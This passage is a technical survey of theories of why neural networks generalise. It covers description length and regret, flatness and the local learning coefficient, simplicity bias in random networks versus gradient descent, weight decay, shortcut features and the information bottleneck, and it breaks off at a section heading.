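They trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and choice of images. Among runs with training accuracy above 85%, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08, and measures based on internal representations also did worse than regret. They also trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, varying the depth, weight decay and rate of dropout (randomly switching off activations during training). The correlations were again above 0.9. Three of these networks, all badly underfitted with training accuracy below 25%, had negative regret, and a description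 length cannot be negative.

These correlations are less surprising than they look, because the two measures are calculated in similar ways. The generalisation gap in loss is the loss on new examples minus the final training loss. The regret per example is the average loss on blocks that the network had not yet been trained on, minus the same final training loss. The last block contained about an eighth of the data, so the network that predicted it had been trained on nearly 90% of the examples.

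The experiments therefore show that, on these two datasets, training runs that predict new examples badly with less data also tend to do so with all of it. An engineer could use this to compare training settings without a separate test set, but would have to train through some 40 stages. The experiments do not show that a short description causes a small gap, because a setting such as weight decay could affect both.

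### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Another approach is to measure how much the loss changes near the final weights. If small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, the weights can be rounded coarsely and described in fewer bits. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant, and argued that networks in such minima should generalise well. Later researchers measured flatness by the curvature of the loss or by its largest increase within a small distance of the final weights. In their experiments, networks that generalised well tended to have flatter minima.

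*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that most of these definitions depend on which weights are used to represent a function. For example, a network that computes w₂ · max(w₁x, 0), with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, outputs 6x for positive x. Adding 0.01 to w₂ changes this to 6.02x. If w₁ is first multiplied by 100 and w₂ divided by 100, the output is still 6x, but adding 0.01 to w₂ changes it to 8x. The rescaled network computes the same function and so generalises equally well, but its minimum is much sharper in the w₂ direction.

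Dinh and colleagues proved that, in networks with this kind of nonlinearity, one can make the curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large without changing the function. Under Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition, all non-trivial minima count as equally flat, because one can keep rescaling the weights indefinitely without changing the loss, which gives the region around each minimum infinite volume. Dinh and colleagues accept the experimental finding that flatter minima have tended to generalise better, but argue that flatness, as usually defined, can't be the reason.

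One fix, proposed in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), is to multiply the curvature by the squared size of the weights. Making a layer's weights 100 times larger divides its curvature by 10,000 and multiplies their squared size by 10,000, so the product stays the same. However, sharpness is still only loosely related to generalisation. In synthetic tasks from *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat networks could generalise perfectly, and sharpness reflected how complex the learned function was.

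### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from 2001 onward, offers a more general answer. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if its parameters can change in some directions without changing the function. Neural networks are singular, partly because their weights can be rescaled in ways that leave the function unchanged. The theory measures complexity by how fast the region of good weights shrinks as the allowed additional loss decreases.

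Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this to individual trained networks. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a minimum w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. When m is 1, the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

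For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below a tolerance ε is a disc of area πε, so the LLC, λ, is 1, and halving the tolerance halves the area. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4, and halving a small tolerance shrinks the area by only about 16%. A bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and λ is lower when changing the weights in some directions affects the loss less. Specifying a region of volume V takes about log₂(1/V) bits, so each halving of a small tolerance adds about λ bits. A network with a low LLC is simple in the sense that it needs few extra bits as the tolerance shrinks.

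Rescaling the weights multiplies the volume by a factor that stays within fixed limits as ε shrinks, so it can change c but not the exponent. The same holds for any smooth, reversible change of the parameters. The LLC therefore avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection, but only because it describes the limit of very small tolerances. At any fixed tolerance, the volume still depends on how the network is parametrised.

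Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to two-part codes. They consider redundancy, the number of extra bits a sender needs compared with a sender who knows the true source of the data. Their code chooses from a finite grid of candidate models and gives the shortest codewords to those that occupy the most volume in weight space. With n examples, a tolerance of about 1/n per example is fine enough, since it lengthens the whole message by only a bounded amount. The volume at that tolerance is roughly n^(−λ), so specifying the model takes about λ log n. The full result is

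redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

For a non-singular model, the leading term is (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of about 1,000 for a network with 1.86 million parameters trained on MNIST. With 60,000 examples, λ log₂ n is about 15,900 bits, while (d/2) log₂ n is 14.8 million bits. These figures leave out the bounded term, which may not be small. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source exactly.

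The theory directly links λ to generalisation in Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights according to how well they fit the data. In this setting, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. Bayesian learning also trades fit against complexity by favouring minima with a low nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss per example. A minimum with a loss of 0.50 nats and λ = 10 has a lower total than one with a loss of 0.49 nats and λ = 100 until n reaches about 104,000. Beyond that, the second minimum's better fit outweighs its extra complexity. Nobody has proved that these results carry over to stochastic gradient descent.

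The exact value of λ is rarely available, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by running a noisy form of gradient descent that stays close to the trained weights, then multiplying the average rise in loss by n/ln n. The estimates matched the known values for networks without nonlinearities, with up to 100 million parameters. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each previous step) all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, even though training loss reached zero in most runs. The LLC can therefore differ between networks with the same training loss, but these experiments too compare training settings and do not isolate the effect of complexity.

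### Testing the LLC on language models

If the LLC measures complexity, networks with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the number of bits needed per parameter should be about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), where λ is the LLC, d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable rise in loss. They tested this on checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding of the weights that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

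Over a large range of training steps, the bits needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each model (an R² of 1 would be a perfect line). But the fits used only the copies within selected ranges. They also excluded everything after step 90,000, because the original training seemed to have become unstable.

The relation was weaker for other kinds of compression. A cruder rounding method gave worse linear fits. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the curve levelled off late in training. Models with a higher LLC also generally tolerated less noise when the noise was scaled to the size of each weight. The pattern was less clear for noise of a fixed size, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Removing attention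 heads (components that move information between positions in the text) gave curves too irregular to compare with the LLC.

Even the good fits could arise because the LLC and the number of bits needed both generally rise as each model trains. Plotting the bits against training steps gives similar curves, and any two quantities that increase steadily during training will correlate. A stronger test would compare models that had trained for equally long and had the same loss but different LLCs.

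Another problem is the size of the estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues themselves call such values unrealistic. At a tolerance of 0.5, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would imply less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, while any rounding of the kind they used takes more than one bit per parameter. This doesn't refute the theory, because the formula leaves out constants and is meant for much smaller tolerances. But it does mean that the experiments support using the LLC only to compare copies of one model under the same estimation settings, not to count the bits in a network.

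### Simplicity relative to an architecture

A low LLC means that a function is easy for a particular architecture to represent, which need not make it simple by an outside standard such as Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a long table of random values. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and small changes in w noticeably change its output, so the LLC is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, and w⁸ stays close to zero over a wide range of w, so the LLC is 1/16. In this model, the random table is therefore the simpler solution as measured by the LLC.

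Showing that training favours a low LLC would therefore not be enough to explain why networks learn functions that people would call simple. Lau and colleagues consider their example contrived. They conjecture that a real network's weights work more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so for neural networks a low LLC may largely agree with what people would call simple.

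## Why would training favour simple functions?

The Occam bound does not explain why training should produce networks with short descriptions. The tendency to select simple functions among those that fit the data is called simplicity bias. It could come from the architecture, if most weight settings produce simple functions. It could also come from the optimiser, if gradient descent tends to reach simpler solutions than random search, or from an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

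### Random weights and simple functions

Researchers study the architecture alone by giving an untrained network random weights and recording which function it computes. They repeat this many times to estimate P(f), the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f.

A very small network shows why P(f) is uneven. It has two hidden units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. Each unit has its own values of w₁, w₂ and b, and switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. The network outputs 1 if at least one unit is on. If each of the six numbers can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶ = 729 settings. The network can compute all 16 functions of two binary inputs, but some functions come from far more settings than others.

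| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 228 |
| Always 0 | 144 |
| Copy the first input | 31 |
| 1 if both inputs are 1 | 25 |
| 1 if exactly one input is 1 | 2 |
| The other 11 functions together | 299 |

To output 0 every time, the network only needs both units to stay off. Each unit stays off in 12 of its 27 settings, so 12 × 12 = 144 settings of the pair work. To detect that exactly one input is 1, one unit must respond only to (1, 0) and the other only to (0, 1). Only one setting of a unit produces each response, and the units can swap roles, so two settings of the pair work. A simple function takes up more of the weight space because it leaves more of the weights free to vary.

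For larger networks, theory and experiments suggest a general bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) estimates the complexity of f in bits, and the constants a and b do not depend on f. The reasoning resembles that behind the Occam bound. Anyone who knows the architecture can in principle work out P(f) for every function and build a code that describes f in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If random networks often compute f, this description is short, so f must be simple.

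The bound is only an upper limit. It would still hold if all functions were equally likely, because nearly all functions are complex and the few simple ones would fall far below their limit. Experiments therefore have to establish whether random networks favour simple functions, and how strongly.

### Weakening the bias

Mingard and colleagues at Oxford measured the bias, then weakened it to see how generalisation changed. They used functions of seven binary inputs. Each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible combinations of inputs, so it can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. They estimated K with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which gives low values to strings with repeated patterns, the kind of string a file-compression program can shorten.

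The networks had ten layers of 40 units and a tanh nonlinearity, which squashes each unit's summed input to between −1 and 1. The initial weights came from a bell curve whose width, σw, ranged from 1 to 8. When σw is large, the network is chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Networks with random weights then compute complex functions more often.

They then trained the networks from 1,000 random starting points until the networks fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half, and choosing among them at random did no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks with σw = 8 made significantly more errors than networks with σw = 1. The σw = 8 networks tended to find functions more complex than the target, while the σw = 1 networks usually found simpler ones.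 When the target was very complex, both did badly, so the bias towards simple functions helps only when the target is simple.

Even at σw = 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity, which is nearly the pattern Mingard and colleagues found at σw = 1. With a = 0.8, functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

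Changing the initial weights also changes where gradient descent starts, which might have caused the errors instead. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the results without modelling gradient descent. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that a random network has that complexity by (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the error rate of the best few functions at that level. This factor is the chance that a function with that error rate fits m random training examples. The predictions captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found, for different targets and amounts of data.

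On MNIST and CIFAR-10, test error also rose as σw increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels made the target more complex and narrowed the gap between the strongly and weakly biased networks. The researchers could not calculate the full prediction for images, so these results count as evidence only because they resemble those from the smaller system.

The strength of the bias depends on the architecture. With ReLU, the common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, changing σw barely affected it. A very strong bias can also do harm. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research in which transformers favoured simple functions so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets the transformers failed to learn from.

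### Gradient descent compared with random sampling

If the architecture is the main source of the bias, gradient descent should find much the same functions as guess-and-check, which draws random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training data. If a random network computes the target function with probability p, guess-and-check tries at most about 1/p different functions on average before one fits. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that it therefore generalises as if it had chosen from a list of that length. The complexity penalty for guess-and-check depends on log(1/p), however many parameters the network has.

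Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two procedures on telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times from different random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network fitted all the training data. Guess-and-check would have taken far too long, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, which describes the behaviour of random networks as their layers become infinitely wide.

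There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 test images. Under both procedures, the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability, and their probabilities under the two typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with the approximation to random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the bias and that the choice of optimiser makes a smaller difference.

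This comparison is limited because an infinitely wide network of this kind does not learn features. Mingard (2025) reports in his thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that the match with random sampling breaks down when networks do learn features. In their study of Boolean functions, Mingard and colleagues also say that much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

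Experiments with real random sampling have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein reported in 2024 that guess-and-check generalised worse than gradient descent, and that wider networks helped only gradient descent. But their training sets had at most 32 examples in two classes, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the amount of data. Other researchers used methods from molecular simulation with much larger training sets and found that most weight settings that fit the data often generalise at least as well as the ones SGD finds.

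Pakman and colleagues examined training sets of intermediate size, with 30, 300 and 600 images in ten classes. They restricted each weight to +1 or −1 and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. To do this, they used a random walk that becomes less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often, and based the estimate on the corrections needed to even out the visits. Across three small image networks and two datasets, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This may explain the conflict, since the optimiser would matter most when there is little data to narrow down the choice.

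In at least one kind of problem, the architecture alone is provably not enough for good generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a network has to recover a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has low rank, meaning that its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns, and the network represents it as a product of weight matrices. Alexander and colleagues proved that, as these matrices become wider, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than ignoring the data. Gradient descent, by contrast, is known to recover the table well. For networks without nonlinearities, they also proved that guess-and-check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly.

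Both effects come from how random matrices multiply. Multiplying wide random matrices gives a table whose entries are nearly independent, so the measured entries don't help predict the rest. Multiplying many random matrices tends to give a table dominated by a single pattern, which is a strong bias towards low rank. The first result is consistent with the agreement on handwritten digits. Random networks tend to treat similar images alike, so they generalise from one digit to another that resembles it. In the matrix problem, the test measurements don't overlap with the training measurements, so similarity doesn't help.

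The choice of optimiser can also change the bias. In most experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), networks learned simpler mappings faster, but an image network trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, showed the opposite pattern.

### Steering towards low curvature

Gradient descent itself has one well-understood bias, which is to move away from regions where the loss is highly curved. Suppose the loss is ½Sx², a bowl with curvature S. Each training step replaces x with (1 − ηS)x, where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and S = 150, the factor is −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. With S = 250, the factor is −1.5, and the jumps grow. The threshold is S = 2/η, here 200.

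When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature, called the sharpness, typically rises until it reaches this threshold. Training usually doesn't break down then, though by the calculation above it should. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. The mechanism can be seen in the loss L = ½yx², which has two weights, x and a positive y. Its lowest points form a valley floor at x = 0, and y is the curvature across the valley. If y is above the threshold, x starts to swing back and forth across the valley. The gradient in the y direction is ½x², so every step with x away from zero reduces y. Once y is below the threshold, the swings die down.

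For a network with many weights, Cohen and colleagues averaged the motion over these swings. When only one direction is unstable, the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

where S(w) is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term acts as a penalty on sharpness, although nobody added one to the loss. The size of σ² follows from the balance between the forces that raise and lower the sharpness. A more general version of the equation accurately predicted the long-term path of training for six kinds of small network, though less well with large step sizes or with abrupt nonlinearities such as ReLU. It covers only full-batch training. Other experiments suggest that small random batches make the effect stronger, but Cohen and colleagues have no equation for that case.

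It is much less clear that this steering leads to simpler functions. The equation describes the weights, and Cohen and colleagues say that it does not show how the penalty affects what a network learns. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument shows that two networks can compute the same function but have very different sharpness.

Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, found that low sharpness can also conflict with small weights, another common stand-in for simplicity. They trained networks with a range of step sizes on the same images, usually 5,000 from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Below a critical step size, the sharpness and size of the final weights barely changed. Above it, larger steps led to lower sharpness but larger weights. In some settings, test error was lowest at an intermediate step size, and it was never lowest where the weights were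 smallest. So neither low sharpness nor small weights can fully explain why gradient descent generalises.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is the most common explicit penalty. At each step it multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 before adding the usual update:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights stay large only if the gradient keeps counteracting the penalty. The penalty cannot be the basic source of simplicity bias, because Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised well without it, but it can strengthen an existing bias.

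Mingard shows how this works in a network with discrete weights whose functions correspond to logical formulas. Each formula joins conditions with "or", and each condition joins inputs or their opposites with "and". For example, "exactly one of two inputs is 1" becomes "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)". In this network, the smallest weights that can compute a function correspond to its shortest formula, so weight decay in effect penalises formula length. Adding weight decay made the network generalise significantly better. No exact correspondence like this is known for ordinary networks, and Matveev and colleagues' results suggest that small weights are at best a rough guide to which solutions generalise.

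### When the simple solution is the wrong one

A bias towards simplicity can lead a network to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but does not reliably predict them elsewhere. For instance, a network might learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses two-part codes to predict when this will happen. A solution that relies on a particular feature has a fixed cost, the description length L of the model. It also has a running cost D for each example, which is the number of extra bits needed because its predictions are not perfect. With N examples, the total is

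L + N × D

Suppose a model that uses the background has L = 100 bits and D = 0.5 bits per example, and one that uses the bird's shape has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the background model needs fewer bits in total, 600 against 1,100. With 10,000 examples, the shape model needs fewer, 2,000 against 5,100. The shape model's L is 900 bits larger, but it uses 0.4 fewer bits per example, so the totals are equal at 900/0.4 = 2,250 examples.

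The researchers tested this by training networks to classify images of coloured digits as below five or not. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the label in only 75% of the images. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape. A network that relied on colour would mostly give wrong answers on images where the link between colour and label was reversed.

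In another experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict at most 85% of them. They used two equally common colour schemes with opposite meanings, which made colour useless by itself. A small watermark at the edge of each image showed which scheme applied, but using it meant memorising 100 arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but would be useless on images without them.

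Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The predicted switches were abrupt, but real networks switched gradually and used both features for a time. The experiments also used small networks and artificial tasks whose features the researchers could separate completely, whereas features in real images overlap.

These failures are compatible with the Occam bound, which covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. A network that uses colour can have a small generalisation gap and still fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or range. Simplicity can therefore explain good performance on familiar kinds of data, but it does not ensure that a network has learned the feature people intended.

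### What counts as simple?

The claim that networks favour simple functions would be trivial if "simple" just meant "easy for a neural network to learn". The colour experiments nearly have this problem. The researchers estimated each feature's fixed description length with a prequential code, so a feature counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples. Their prediction could still have been wrong, because they measured each feature separately and then predicted which one would win when both were present. But it cannot explain why the network learns colour more easily than shape.

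The study of Boolean functions avoids this circularity. Mingard and colleagues calculated each function's Lempel–Ziv complexity from its list of outputs, without using a network, so it was an empirical finding that random networks favour functions with low complexity. For images, they had to use a different measure, the share of images that lie close to a boundary between classes. Other researchers have used other measures, including how straight those boundaries are. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes one based on frequency, but no measure is generally accepted.

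Independent measures of simplicity also only partly predict which functions networks favour. In the two-input network above, 41 settings produce "at least one input is 1", while only 6 produce "at least one input is 0". The two functions are equally simple by most standards, since swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs turns one into the other. The difference comes from details of the architecture, such as a unit staying off when its sum is exactly zero.

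Parity, the function that determines whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is a more important example. A one-line program can compute it for any number of inputs, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the kind of logical formula Mingard studied needs 64 conditions to express parity over seven inputs, and each condition involves all seven. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, explain why parity is also hard for transformers. Any Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of parities over subsets of its inputs. If a function needs only a few small subsets, a transformer can compute it with small weights and low sharpness. Parity over all the inputs requires the largest subset, and the solution Lintilhac and Shaikh constructed for it has larger weights and higher sharpness.

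From these constructions they derived a bound on test error, assuming that training finds a solution with weights no larger and sharpness no higher than in their own. In their experiments, weight size and sharpness were both about a hundred times lower in trained networks than in the constructions. For parity, the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the transformer must answer in one pass, but only linearly if it can write out intermediate results first (chain of thought). Parity is therefore a much simpler function for a transformer that can work step by step than for one that must answer immediately.

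## Do networks generalise by discarding information about their inputs?

Description length and the LLC measure the complexity of a network's weights. According to another version of the compression account, which concerns activations, networks generalise because their layers discard whatever in the input does not help to predict the label. To recognise a bird in a photograph, for example, a network needs the bird's shape but not the arrangement of the leaves behind it. If an early layer discards the information about the leaves, later layers can't base their answer on it.

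### The information bottleneck

The mutual information I(A;B) between two quantities A and B is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. It equals H(A) − H(A|B), where the entropy H(A) is the average number of bits needed to describe A, and H(A|B) is the average number still needed by someone who knows B.

Suppose the input X is two fair coin flips and the label Y is the result of the first. A layer's activations, called its representation Z, could keep different parts of X:

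| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | I(X;Z) − 2 I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flips | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The first flip | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The second flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether both are heads | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999, is the problem of finding the representation that minimises

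I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The constant β sets the weight of a bit about the label relative to a bit about the input. In the last column of the table, β is 2, and the best choice is to keep only the first flip. If β is below 1, it is best to keep nothing.

A representation that holds k bits of information about the input in effect sorts inputs into about 2^k groups, and the later layers only have to learn a label for each group. With fewer groups, each contains more training examples, so chance quirks of the training sample should affect the learned labels less.

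### The two-phase claim

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training solves this problem without being designed to. They trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs into two classes. To estimate the information in each layer, they divided each unit's activation range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bins each pattern's activations fell into.

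Training, averaged over 50 runs, had two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred passes through the data, I(Z;Y) rose as the training error fell. In the much longer compression phase, I(X;Z) fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of SGD. Once the error is small, the gradient varies between batches by much more than its average size, so the weights move randomly among settings that fit the data. They argued that this random movement erases detail about the inputs, and they believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

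Some of their results fitted this less well. When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the labels. They compared this loss to overfitting. On MNIST, they checked only that the gradients changed in the expected way and did not measure information.

### Activation functions and bins

In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the compression phase in tanh networks but found none in ReLU networks. Both generalised well.

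They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh. If w is very small, all activations are close to zero and fall into a few bins, so the measured information is low. A larger w spreads them over more bins, which raises the measured information. If w is very large, nearly all activations are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about one bit. As training increases the weights, the measured information rises and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs give zero and the rest spread over more and more bins as w grows, so the measured information only rises.

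In other experiments, compression did not reliably accompany good generalisation. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed strongly but still overfitted somewhat. Linear networks never compressed, though some generalised well and others overfitted badly. Tanh networks also compressed about as much when every training step used the full dataset, so randomness in training was not the cause of compression.

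The dispute then turned to how to estimate mutual information. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a response during the public review of the critique accused Saxe and colleagues of not knowing how to do it. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) used bins that adapt to the activations and did find compression in some networks whose activations have no upper limit. The amount varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

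All these measurements have a more basic problem. A trained network normally has no randomness, so the same input always gives the same activations. With a strictly increasing nonlinearity such as tanh, different inputs also almost always give different activations, even if the difference is tiny, so the representation identifies the input exactly. This means I(X;Z) cannot fall. It is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in every layer throughout training for 4,096 equally likely patterns, and infinite for continuous inputs.

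Since the true value cannot fall, the measured fall must come from the binning. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes it to clustering. During training, inputs of the same class produce increasingly similar activations, so more of them share a bin. When the researchers added noise inside the network, which makes mutual information finite, they found genuine compression, and clustering accounted for that too. Clustering is a real effect of training, but its measured size depends on the width of the bins, which the network doesn't use.

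### An encoder that memorises

Even a perfect measurement of I(X;Z) would leave a gap in the argument. The argument about groups assumes that the encoder (the layers that turn X into Z) is fixed before anyone sees the training data, but training a neural network also shapes its encoder.

*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives a simple counterexample with two equally common classes. The encoder is a lookup table that outputs the correct label for every training input. On the training set, Z holds only one bit about the input, the label, so the representation is ideal by the bottleneck's standard. On new inputs the encoder can output anything. The representation would look compressed even with random labels, although the encoder would have to store every label.

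The example refutes a bound that Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019:

generalisation gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this would guarantee a gap of at most 0.10 for a 10-bit representation. The lookup table has a one-bit representation but can have a much larger gap.

Even when the encoder is fixed, a small number of bits doesn't guarantee that a small training set is enough, because entropy is an average. Suppose a source produces the same input 99% of the time, and one of more than 2⁹⁰ others the rest of the time. Its entropy can be as low as one bit, yet no feasible training set would cover the rare inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to guarantee an error below ε can therefore grow exponentially in 1/ε.

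Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the argument by adding a term for the encoder. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

generalisation gap ≲ √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n)

The first term is the information that Z keeps about the input beyond what the label reveals. In the coin example, it is one bit if Z keeps both flips and zero if Z keeps only the first. The second term, I(φ;S), measures how much the trained encoder φ reveals about the training set S. It is zero if the encoder was trained on other data. For a lookup table of n random two-class labels, it is at least n bits, and the bound guarantees nothing useful.

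The bound holds for whichever layer gives the lowest total. Counting more layers as part of the encoder lowers the first term, because later layers can only lose information about the input. It also raises the second term, because the encoder then includes more of the trained weights.

Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both terms for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, adding noise to the activations for the measurement. When they took the lowest value over layers, the first term alone had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap in loss, and the sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.85. The advantage nearly disappears in rank correlations, which consider only the order of the networks: the first term averaged over layers scored 0.85, and the sum scored 0.86. The proof needs the encoder term, but these networks give only weak evidence that it improves predictions. Kawaguchi and colleagues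 also say that limiting this information is one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

### From activations back to weights

The encoder term connects the bottleneck to description length. Yang and colleagues, whose work on regret appeared earlier, show how. Let Xᵐ be the m training inputs and Zᵐ their representations under the trained encoder φ. There are two ways to add up what Zᵐ and φ together reveal about Xᵐ, depending on which of them comes first. Setting the two sums equal gives

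I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ) = I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ|φ) + I(Xᵐ;φ) − I(Xᵐ;φ|Zᵐ)

The first term on the right is the information the representations carry once the encoder is fixed, which is the quantity used in the original theory. The second corrects for the encoder's dependence on the training inputs. The third is subtracted to avoid double counting. It is never negative, so the sum of the first two terms is an upper limit on the left-hand side.

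In an extreme case, the training set is a single two-bit input, and training produces an encoder that outputs that input whatever it receives. Once this encoder is fixed, its output never varies, so the first term is zero and the representation looks perfectly compressed. But the encoder reveals both bits of the training input, so the second term is 2. The third is zero, which makes I(Xᵐ;Zᵐ) equal to 2.

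Yang and colleagues then bound the correction by the length of a code for the weights θ, assuming that each weight has finitely many possible values:

I(Xᵐ;φ) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ average code length of θ

Kawaguchi and colleagues' I(φ;S) measures how much information the encoder φ carries about the training set S. It can't exceed the entropy of the encoder, which is at most the entropy of the weights because the weights determine the encoder. Codes of the kind used in the Occam bound are, on average, at least as long as the entropy of the weights. A network with a short description therefore can't have memorised much of its training set in its encoder.

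Yang and colleagues conclude that a network whose weights have a short code is also compressed in the sense of the repaired bottleneck. This conclusion is too strong, because the code length limits only the correction. An encoder that copies its input has a very short code but discards no information. The limit may also be far above the correction's true value, especially if the code lists every weight in full.

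### Tests with finite information

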